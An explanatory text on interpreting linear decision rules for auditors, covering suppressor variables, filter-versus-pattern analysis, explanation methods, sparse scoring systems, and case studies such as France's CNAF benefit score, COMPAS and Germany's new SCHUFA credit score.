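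The rules stop being equivalent when an applicant's two recorded incomes don't match. If a clerk mistypes the yearly income, the rule with weights (2, 0) is unaffected, but the rule with weights (0, 2) gives a wrong score. An auditor who submits invented applicants and changes one income at a time would therefore find differences between these rules that don't appear for any correctly recorded applicant.

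### A feature that cancels noise

A feature can even get a large weight without carrying any information about the answer. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance. So x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the rule x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. If s and d are independent and each is equally often 1 and −1, there are four equally common cases:

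| s | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Someone who sees only x₂ can only guess s. Someone who sees only x₁ knows s when x₁ is 2 or −2 and has to guess when it is 0, so they are right 75% of the time. Someone who sees both features is always right. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It carries no information about s but gets a weight because it cancels noise in another feature.

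Wilming, Budding and colleagues give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023). A substance in the blood signals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good rule subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a nonzero weight. A doctor who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

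A suppressor can have the largest weight, so ignoring small weights does not solve the problem. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the two groups differ only in x₁, yet the best possible linear rule gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. In their data, x₁ alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the right answer, x₂ alone 0.04, and the weighted sum 0.92. Training methods that set many weights to zero do not solve it either, because removing the suppressor would make the rule less accurate.

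A suppressor is easily mistaken for a confounded feature, one that is associated with the answer only because something else affects both. *Feature salience* (2026) describes how a watermark on photographs can act as a suppressor. If the watermark overlaps the object but is equally common in all categories, the best classifier subtracts it from the object. If photographers of horses used the watermark more often than other photographers, it would be confounded, and the classifier could use it as a sign of a horse. The second classifier will fail on horses without the watermark, but both classifiers give the watermark a weight.

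### Filter and pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts the answer from a mixture. They compute a second vector from it, the pattern, which shows how each feature varies with the score. To derive it, measure every feature as a deviation from its average, so that the score is z = w·x, and write the features as

x = a z + ε,

where a is the pattern and ε is whatever part of the features is uncorrelated with the score. Multiply both sides by z and average over all cases. The left side becomes the covariance of each feature with the score, which is Σw, where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the features. On the right, the average of z² is the variance of the score, wᵀΣw, and the average of εz is zero. So Σw = a (wᵀΣw), and

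a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Each entry of a is also the slope of the line that best predicts that feature from the score.

In the example with s and d, both have a variance of 1. The variance of x₁ is therefore 2, that of x₂ is 1, and their covariance is 1, because they share d. With w = (1, −1), this gives

Σw = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0),

wᵀΣw = 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1,

so the pattern is (1, 0). The suppressor has dropped out. The pattern also settles the case of the two identical incomes, since (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, −1) all have the pattern (0.5, 0.5).

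An auditor reads the filter to learn what the rule does with a feature, and the pattern to learn what varies with the rule's output. The two can point in opposite directions, as three rules for the same data show:

| Rule | Score in terms of s and d | Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | s + d | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| x₁ − 0.5x₂ | s + 0.5d | (1, −0.5) | (1.2, 0.4) |
| x₁ − x₂ | s | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

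The scores vary with x₂ under the rule that ignores it, but not under the rule that gives it the most weight. This matters when x₂ is a protected attribute. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, although normal blood pressure rises with age. A rule without age would give older people higher scores for no good reason, and a weight on age can remove the difference. The paper argues that a regulator who finds a weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model still has to determine whether the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence.

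In the 2013 paper on brain recordings, Haufe and colleagues also ran a simulation with 64 channels, in which they knew where the signal was. They mixed a weak signal with a strong disturbance and random noise, and trained logistic regressions on 100 such datasets. The weights had a correlation with the true pattern of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a squared penalty. All three versions put large weights on channels that contained the disturbance but no signal, and did so consistently enough to be statistically significant. Patterns computed from the same weights had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

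In these results, the covariance of each channel with the right answer, computed without any classifier, did about as well as the pattern. For rules fitted by least squares, Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern is always proportional to these covariances, so it adds nothing to a comparison of each feature with the answer. The pattern is more useful when the right answers are unavailable, or when a rule differs from the best one. For example, the half-corrected rule in the table has a pattern of 0.4 for x₂ because its scores still vary with d.

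The pattern also depends on units. Changing a feature from euros to thousands of euros multiplies its weight by 1,000 and divides its entry in the pattern by 1,000. Computing the pattern also requires data on the people being scored, so nobody could do it from CNAF's published code alone.

Whitening the features before training makes them uncorrelated with equal variances, so a filter and its pattern become proportional. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines this approach in a two-feature problem. However, the same data can be whitened in many ways, and choosing the helpful one requires already knowing which feature is the suppressor. In the example with s and d, one way is to keep x₂ and replace x₁ with the part that x₂ cannot predict, which is s. The rule then needs no weight on x₂. Another way is to keep x₁ and replace x₂ with the part that x₁ cannot predict.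 Both new features then get equally large weights, and the second is a mixture of s and d, no longer a suppressor.

### What explanation methods make of a suppressor

Many methods are meant to show which features matter to a classifier, even when the classifier is too complicated for anyone to read its weights. Wilming and colleagues tested a wide range of these methods on 8 × 8 pixel images. The signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a disturbance was in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right corner contained suppressors but no signal. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. At the highest strength, their logistic regressions almost always classified the images correctly.

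Some of the methods they tested work with any classifier. Permutation importance shuffles one feature between cases and measures how much performance drops. LIME fits a small linear rule to the classifier's outputs around one input. SHAP divides the score among the features using a formula from game theory, and Anchors searches for a few features that are enough to keep the decision unchanged. Others, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the score back through the layers of a neural network. The researchers also tested the plain weights, the pattern, two extensions of the pattern to neural networks (PatternNet and PatternAttribution) and FIRM, which measures how much the average score varies with one feature.

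The score measures how well each method ranked pixels with signal above pixels without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the highest signal strength, the pattern, its two extensions and FIRM came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, and Anchors did badly. The plain weights, LIME, SHAP, Anchors, permutation importance and relevance propagation all assigned importance to the upper right corner. Permutation importance and relevance propagation rated it above the lower left, where there was signal and no disturbance.

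The test favours the pattern, because it counts a pixel as important if the pixel varies with the right answer, which is nearly what the pattern measures. The test still shows that maps from the other methods are poor evidence of where the information about the answer lies. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which did best on the test, produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset. That map barely resembled the image, so it would hardly help explain why that image got its score.

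Failures in a simulation might come from the particular data, so *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a problem with two features. The first is the right answer plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and the second is pure noise with standard deviation s₂. If c is the correlation between the two noises, the best rule gives the second feature −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first. The formulas show that whenever c is not zero, the second feature gets credit from the plain weights, permutation importance, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients (which add up the effects of small changes on the way from a reference input), nearest counterfactuals and pixel flipping (which removes a feature and measures the damage). Researchers often use pixel flipping to check whether other explanations are correct,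 but it makes the same error as many of the methods it is used to check.

The pattern and FIRM give the second feature exactly zero. So do M-plots, which show the average score among cases that share a value of one feature. Applied to the rule x₁ − x₂, with s and d of variance 1, some of these definitions give the following numbers:

| Method | What it measures | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Change in score per unit | 1 | −1 |
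| Pixel flipping | Mean squared error after setting the weight to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | Mean squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
| M-plot | Slope of the average score among cases with the same value | 0.5 | 0 |
| FIRM | Standard deviation of that average | 0.71 | 0 |
| Pattern | Slope of the feature against the score | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows describe what happens when someone changes one feature and leaves the other alone. The last three describe cases as they occur, where x₁ and x₂ tend to rise and fall together. Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of those methods to their use of the data's correlations. But using the correlations is not sufficient, because one version of SHAP also uses them and still assigns importance to the suppressor.

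### Paper documents in the French benefit score

Real features are rarely pure suppressors, but a weight can still be completely inconsistent with a raw comparison. One variable in CNAF's 2018 model is the number of paper documents the agency received from a household in the past 18 months. The last column below gives the odds ratio calculated from the raw rates alone.

| Paper documents | Share of files | Odds ratio in the model | Files with a large overpayment | Raw odds ratio |
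|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 1 | 7.9% | 1 |
| 1 to 13 | 52.1% | 0.9 | 12.7% | 1.7 |
| 14 to 17 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 22.7% | 3.4 |
| 18 or more | 3.5% | 1.3 | 13.0% | 1.7 |

Households that sent 14 to 17 documents had large overpayments nearly three times as often as households that sent none, yet the model lowers a household's score for sending that many. Both results are correct because the raw rates compare all households in the two groups, which differ in many other ways, while the model's odds ratio compares households that match on every variable except paperwork.

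Suppose one household has received minimum income for at least 13 of the past 18 months and the in-work top-up for at least seven, and its members have moved in and out of work. A second, otherwise similar household received neither benefit and has no quarterly income on record. The model multiplies the first household's odds by 1.8, 1.3 and 2 for these differences, which makes them 4.7 times the second's. If the first household also sent 15 documents and the second sent none, the factor of 0.7 for documents reduces this to 3.3, which is still a much higher risk. If many of the households that send a lot of documents are like the first one, their raw rate will be high despite the low odds ratio for documents.

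A standard logistic regression without a penalty matches the observed share of positive cases, on average, in every category that has its own weight. If CNAF fitted its model this way, files with 14 to 17 documents had an average predicted risk of 22.7% in the sample, the same as their observed rate, even though the weight for that category lowers the predicted risk.

Neither number is a causal effect. The raw rate does not show that sending documents leads to overpayments, since a household whose circumstances keep changing probably has both more paperwork and more errors. Nor does the odds ratio show that sending documents prevents overpayments. Staff may correct more mistakes in files with a lot of evidence, or the number of documents may stand in for something the model lacks. The odds ratio may also be partly due to chance, as only 2.3% of files are in this category, the table has no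 margins of error, and the odds ratio jumps from 0.7 to 1.3 at the eighteenth document. A household can be sure of the effect on its score. With everything else unchanged, a fourteenth document multiplies the odds behind the score by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, whether or not it affects the household's actual payments.

Other rows have similar reversals. Households where an earlier check found nothing wrong have an odds ratio of 0.8, but 22.5% of them had a large overpayment, about twice the share in the whole sample. This is probably because the agency had picked these households for their high earlier scores. They were a high-risk group from the start, and a clean result lowers the estimate only somewhat.

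### The dispute over "importance"

Researchers agree on the arithmetic behind these examples but disagree about what to call important. Wilming, Haufe and their co-workers hold that a method should credit a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the right answer, because readers of an explanation assume that association. For example, a doctor who sees that a diagnosis rests on something unrelated to the disease might reject a good classifier. Chen and colleagues argue that the right definition of importance depends on the use, and that users must choose between being true to the model and being true to the data.

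A feature's Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP computes, is the change in the expected score when the feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. There are two common ways to compute the expected score while some features are unknown. The interventional version treats the unknown features as independent of the known ones. For a linear rule, this gives the weight times the feature's deviation from its average. The conditional version takes into account what the known features reveal about the others. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

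In the case with s = 1 and d = −1, x₁ is 0, x₂ is −1 and the score is 1. The interventional version gives all the credit to x₂, while the conditional version splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Both are right to give x₂ some credit, because x₁ = 0 is compatible with both answers and learning that x₂ is −1 determines which is correct. A feature that provides no information about the answer alone can determine it when combined with another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats this as collider bias, an association that appears between two unrelated causes once their common effect is known. The association is useful for predicting s, but it is a bias when the goal is to learn what s depends on.

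For loan applicants, Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending platform LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both versions and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This had to happen because, in a linear rule, a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the change in score from setting it to its average. Still, the experiment shows that an applicant given the other ranking may be told to change a feature that the rule does not use.

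The conditional version is better at revealing indirect influences. In one example, a model predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but the conditional version gave it credit because it is correlated with features in the model. An auditor could look for the influence of a deleted protected attribute in the same way, though checking correlations is simpler and would also reveal it.

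An auditor who asks what a rule computes has good reason to take the suppressor's weight into account, because it can change decisions. Under the rule x₁ − x₂ with a threshold of 0, a person with x₁ = 0.5 is accepted if x₂ is 0 and refused if x₂ is 1. An explanation that gave x₂ zero importance would hide this difference. If x₂ is sex or age, the difference in treatment may be unlawful even if using x₂ makes the scores more accurate.

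*Explainable AI needs formalization* replies that it may be impossible in practice to change x₂ alone. If the disturbance d grows by 1, x₁ and x₂ both grow by 1 and the score stays the same. Which change is relevant depends on the situation. A typing error or a false statement changes only a person's recorded age, so the weight gives its effect on the score. Actual ageing also changes blood pressure, so the weight on age alone is a very inaccurate measure of its effect.

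Requiring an association with the answer can also exclude features that matter when rules are not linear. In Poole and Mackworth's network example, the right answer is y if x is 1 and z if x is 0. If all combinations are equally common, x has no association with the answer, even though it determines which of the other two inputs counts. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not yet cover information in the relationship between features. They suggest combining the two views by reporting only features that both influence the model and are associated with the answer. In the example with s and d, that report would include only x₁, and an auditor would not learn that x₂ can reverse a decision. It would be better to list the features that influence the model separately from those associated with the answer.

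## Rules short enough for a person to read

An auditor can examine every weight in a rule with two features, but a rule that sorts emails may have a weight for every word in the dictionary. Under the strict standard for transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a person should be able to work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time. To meet this standard, designers remove features, simplify the weights, or both. CNAF, for example, used 33 variables in its 2014 model, then 17 and 11 in its two 2026 models.

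### Setting weights to zero

Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise a loss. If yᵢ is 1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one, and zᵢ is the score, each case adds

log(1 + exp(−yᵢzᵢ))

to the loss. This is close to 0 when the score has the right sign and is far from 0. The L1 penalty, which the lasso uses, adds λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), where the designer chooses λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features in the rule.

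The L1 penalty removes features because its pull towards 0 stays equally strong as a weight gets smaller. If the loss for a single weight w is ½(w − a)², the best weight without a penalty is a. Adding λ|w| moves the best weight towards 0 by λ, and any weight that would cross 0 stops there. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 1.5 becomes 1 and a weight of 0.4 becomes 0. A squared penalty of ½λw² would divide both original weights by 1.5, giving 1 and 0.27. Its pull weakens as the weight gets smaller, so it never quite removes a feature.

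The weights of the remaining features also shrink, as the drop from 1.5 to 1 shows. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object that a penalty strong enough to leave only a handful of features distorts their weights and makes the rule less accurate. Removing features can also change what the remaining weights mean. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of flu vaccination, whose weight in a rule for flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the rule also includes features for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

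### Whole-number score cards

A scoring system is a linear rule with few features and small whole-number weights, usually called points. In the early twentieth century, criminologists used a 21-point system to predict whether a prisoner would succeed on parole. Doctors still use CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more.

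Designers traditionally chose the points by expert judgement or by rounding the weights of a logistic regression. Rounding can badly distort the weights. Liu and colleagues give the example of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first feature is no longer worth more than the second, and half of the features drop out of the model. Doubling the weights before rounding would give 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is closer to the original proportions, but there are infinitely many possible multipliers.

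Newer methods search for the best whole numbers directly. SLIM looks for a card that makes few wrong yes-or-no decisions and charges a fixed penalty for every feature used. RiskSLIM minimises the logistic loss instead, so its cards also give probabilities. FasterRisk solves a similar problem approximately:

minimise Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)/m)),

where at most k weights differ from 0, every weight is a whole number from −5 to 5, the constant b is a whole number and the multiplier m is positive. Dividing by m lets the points stay small and whole while the probabilities remain flexible. The user never sees m, because the card comes with a table that converts each score into a risk.

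Trying every card is impractical because choosing five features from 100 and assigning their points gives about 7.5 trillion combinations, even before choosing b and m. FasterRisk instead uses a search that takes minutes on a laptop. It starts with fractional weights and adds one feature at a time, keeping the ten best rules at each size. It then collects rules that have different features and nearly as low a loss. Finally, it tries a range of multipliers for each rule and rounds the weights one at a time, checking the effect on the loss each time.

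Liu and colleagues publish two cards made from the same data on breast lesions. A spiculated margin has spikes radiating from it, and a circumscribed margin is sharply defined.

| | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
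| Score that means a 50% risk of cancer | 2 | 3 |

A 62-year-old woman whose lesion has an irregular shape and a circumscribed margin gets 4 − 5 + 3 = 2 points on the first card, a risk of 50%. At 59 she would have had −1 point and a risk of 28.6%, because the age bin that adds 3 points starts at 60. Each point multiplies the odds by about 1.36, which corresponds to an m of about 3.3.

The first card gives a risk of 71.4% for every score of 5 or more, but the underlying formula gives about 90% for the maximum score of 9. The data also come from patients who had a biopsy. A score of 0 means a 35% risk for them, but the risk would be far lower for a woman with the same score at a routine screening.

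### Many rules with almost the same accuracy

The two cards are almost equally good at ranking new patients. The chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one (counting ties as half) is 0.853 for the first card and 0.859 for the second. But they can give the same patient different risks. A 62-year-old with an oval lesion and a spiculated margin has a risk of 57.6% on the first card and 72.2% on the second. If the lesion is neither oval nor irregular and has a spiculated margin, the first card gives a 40-year-old and a 50-year-old the same risk of 50%, while the second gives the 40-year-old 42.1%.

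The Rashomon set is the set of all rules of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible. It is named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set tends to be large when features overlap, because one can stand in for another, and when outcomes are hard to predict, because no rule can do much better than many others. A large set is more likely to contain a short rule, which is why shortening a rule often reduces accuracy only slightly.

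A short rule is not guaranteed to be as accurate as a longer one. For example, a handful of pixels will not identify the object in a photograph. The statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced the term "Rashomon effect", criticized simple linear models. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), he complained that researchers drew conclusions from regression weights without checking whether the model fitted the data. A designer who chooses a short rule should therefore compare its accuracy on new cases with that of the best longer rule.

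The Rashomon set means that a rule's reliance on a feature may have been avoidable. If an equally accurate rule omits the feature, the original rule's owner cannot claim that accuracy required it. CNAF, for instance, told the Conseil d'État that economic circumstances were unavoidable in its model. An auditor with the 12,000 files behind that model could look for a comparably accurate rule that doesn't use economic circumstances.

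*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) describes how to use a solver to find, without listing every rule, the scoring system that most favours one group over another while keeping the loss within the tolerance. Repeating the search in the other direction gives the full range of differences between the groups. If even the most even-handed rule in the set treats the groups very differently, the owner has a better case that the difference is hard to avoid, though only for scoring systems built from the same features. A looser tolerance makes more features look dispensable.

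### Two features for predicting reoffending

The best-known example of a short rule matching a longer one involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with logistic regressions on records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a person would reoffend within two years in 65.4% of cases. A logistic regression with seven features was right in 66.6% of cases, and one with only age and the number of previous convictions was right in 66.8%.

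Dressel and Farid contrasted their two features with the 137 available to COMPAS. The tool's owner replied that its risk score uses only six inputs and that the remaining questions assess a defendant's needs. The reduction was therefore much smaller than first appeared, but the result still gives courts little reason to pay for a secret formula.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica, the news organisation that compiled the records, had kept some recent defendants who reoffended while dropping comparable ones who did not. This raised the share who reoffended from about 36% to 45%. At the lower rate, predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 64% of the time. The two rules may match mainly because neither predicts very well.

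Dressel and Farid also found that people recruited online predicted about as accurately as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, replicated that result under similar conditions but found that algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants were not told after each case whether they had been right.

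### Germany's SCHUFA score

A much larger experiment with a short rule began in Germany on 17 March 2026. SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, holds data on about 68 million people, and its scores can affect whether someone gets a loan, a flat or a phone contract. According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, the new score replaces about 250 data points with twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. People can add up their own points from a table on its website, which Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, reproduces:

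| Criterion | Points | Full points for |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None on record |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | No credit line, or one over two years old |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None |
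| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | None or one |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan, or at most three years left |
| Instalment loan status | 0–19 | A loan properly repaid |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | A mortgage, or a guarantee for one |
| Identity check | 0–38 | A check on record |

The totals run from 100 to 999. Anyone with an unpaid default gets no score, and companies that request one learn only that there is a default.

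Payment defaults have by far the highest maximum number of points. But everyone with a score gets at least 100 of them, so this criterion can separate two people by at most 164 points. The two criteria that count enquiries can together separate them by up to 216. SCHUFA puts the weight of enquiries at around 20%, half of what it was in the old score for banks.

Some of the bins lead to surprising comparisons. A default settled two years ago still lowers the score by 112 points, while moving house after 20 years at the same address lowers it by 94, because the points for that criterion go back to 0. SCHUFA's reason is that, statistically, people who have moved recently are more likely to get into payment difficulties.

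A person without a credit card gets 24 points, but someone with a new first card gets none for the first six months. The new card also counts as a contract in the past year, which lowers the points for another criterion from 117 to 82 if the person had no other contracts that year. Getting a first card can therefore lower the score by 59 points at once. A year later, the person gets 23 points for the card, still one fewer than for having no card.

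Age is not one of the criteria, but several of them depend on how long a person has had something. Someone who gets a first bank contract and credit card at 18 cannot reach the maximum for the card until age 33 or for the contract until age 38. According to Jäger, SCHUFA responds that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a score it rates as good or excellent.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, analyses complaints made to consumer advice centres from March to May 2026. People complained that they lost points for moving, for switching to a cheaper bank or for never having needed a credit card. A 22-year-old objected to losing points for the short history that anyone of that age has. The cases were chosen because they were striking, so they don't show how common such problems are.

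One person with no debts and more than 300,000 euros in available funds had a score of 695. Savings are not among the twelve criteria. Someone who has never had a loan or a credit card can reach at most 877 points, and a recent move or a few enquiries could account for the remaining gap. Readers can check this in the table, but doing so does not resolve the complaint that wealth should count.

Others complained that their rating had dropped when SCHUFA changed systems, although their finances had not changed, and that SCHUFA gave only general answers when they asked why. The table can explain a person's new score but not the drop, because the drop also depends on the old formula. According to SCHUFA figures cited by Huertas, 83% of people stayed in the same rating class, 9% rose and 8% fell, which is more than five million of 68 million people. The short rule therefore mostly agrees with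 the long one, but these figures don't measure which predicts defaults better.

An auditor who has the table still lacks the default rate at each score, which is needed to convert points into a probability, and the rule that a given company applies. Lenders set their own cut-offs, and banks often consider income as well. SCHUFA reported that only about 25% of the companies that had bought its old industry scores were using the new one, and expected about half to do so by the end of 2026. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Until then, an applicant who calculates a good score under the published rule may still be refused because the company uses an unpublished one.

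### Do people read short rules correctly?

Publishing a short rule helps only if people can use what they read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used the same kind of weighted sum as a linear decision rule, but it predicted a price instead of making a yes-or-no decision.

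In the first experiment, 1,250 participants were randomly assigned to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. All participants saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all of these apartments. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw the prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

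People who saw the two-feature model's weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow their model more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. On average, participants would have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a model's mistake. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

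In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than the other groups, including those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison. One possible reason for the result is that the eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which offset the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. A reader could easily mistake such a weight for an error.

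In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this with another 800 participants, and warned some of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant when there was one.

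There appears to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted demand for bicycles with the help of a model. Those who saw plots of how each feature affected its predictions made slightly smaller errors, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.090). *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) argues that an explanation should at least let people predict a system's decisions, but acknowledges that this need not make them better at working with the system. The apartment experiments are a good example of people predicting a model better without working better with it.

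The participants in those experiments were ordinary people pricing one apartment after another, and an auditor has a different job. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves read the model's weights, saw that it would greatly overvalue extra bathrooms, and invented an apartment to demonstrate this. They say this would have been much harder with a hidden model. An auditor can do the same with any short rule by looking for a weight that would give an absurd result for some combination of inputs, then submitting that combination.

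## Explaining one decision by projection

People affected by a rule usually want to know about the decision it made in their own case. Even when every weight is public, "why was I refused?" has several correct answers, because it can mean what set this applicant apart from others, how close the decision was, or what would have changed it. For a linear rule, a short formula gives each answer.

The rule with weights w = (1, −1) and constant b = 0 gives the input x = (3, 1) a score z of 3 − 1 = 2. This is above the threshold of 0, so the answer is yes.

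### Contributions depend on the baseline

A feature's contribution to the score is its weight times the difference between its value and a baseline value:

wⱼ(xⱼ − baselineⱼ).

From a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ contributes 1 × 3 = 3 and x₂ contributes −1 × 1 = −1. The contributions always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, here 2 − 0. Every baseline on the decision boundary has a score of 0, so the total is 2 for all of them, but the split varies widely:

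| Baseline | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2 |

The same value of x₂ counts against the decision, makes no difference, or accounts for all of it, depending on the baseline. All the rows are correct, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

Zero is often a poor baseline, because comparing an applicant with someone aged 0 is not useful. Interventional SHAP uses the average of each feature instead, but the lender might not accept the average applicant. Chen and colleagues note that in the experiment on LendingClub data, where applicants' features were reset to average values, people already close to the average could not lower their predicted risk much.

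The lender's refused applicant had 600 euros left each month and three late payments. The applicant falls short only on money when compared with someone who just passes with 800 euros and three late payments, and only on late payments when compared with someone who just passes with 600 euros and two late payments.

This choice has legal consequences in the United States, where lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit or tell applicants that they can ask for them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) notes that the official interpretations of the relevant regulation describe several ways to select the reasons, such as comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants.

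Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and scored them with a model made of many small decision trees. One refused applicant had a recent serious payment problem and was using 53% of their revolving credit. The payment problem contributed most to the gap in scores between this applicant and a broad sample of people who had only just passed. Credit use contributed most to the gap between this applicant and passing applicants whose payment histories were more similar, and who used 27% of their credit on average. A lender could therefore change the main reason it gives by choosing a different comparison group, without changing the model or the decision. An auditor who reviews such reasons should ask which group the lender used.

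Sudjianto and Burakov also treat a person's credit balance, credit limit and percentage of credit used as a single block. The percentage is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of the three with a baseline value would describe a person who cannot exist.

### Distance and the nearest counterfactual

The signed distance from an input to the decision boundary is

(w·x + b) / ‖w‖,

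where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the distance is 2/√2 = √2, or about 1.41, and its sign shows which side of the boundary the input is on. Doubling all the weights and the constant doubles the score but leaves the distance unchanged. For ranking people under one rule, the distance adds nothing to the score, because every score is divided by the same number. It is more useful for checking whether small errors in the data could matter. No combination of changes with a total length below √2 can reverse this decision.

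The shortest path to the boundary runs along w, so the nearest boundary point has the form x′ = x − t·w for some number t. Its score must be 0, which gives z − t‖w‖² = 0 and therefore

x′ = x − (z/‖w‖²) w.

In the example, z and ‖w‖² are both 2, so the nearest point on the boundary is (3, 1) − (1, −1) = (2, 2). Finding this point is called projecting the input onto the boundary. When a score of exactly 0 counts as a yes, (2, 2) still gets a yes, so a counterfactual must lie slightly beyond it.

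*Invertible Network for Classification and Biomarker Selection for ASD* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2019) explains a linear classifier's decision by the difference x − x′, here (1, −1). Multiplying each entry by its weight and taking the absolute value gives the feature's importance. The paper then extends the method to a neural network that classifies brain scans.

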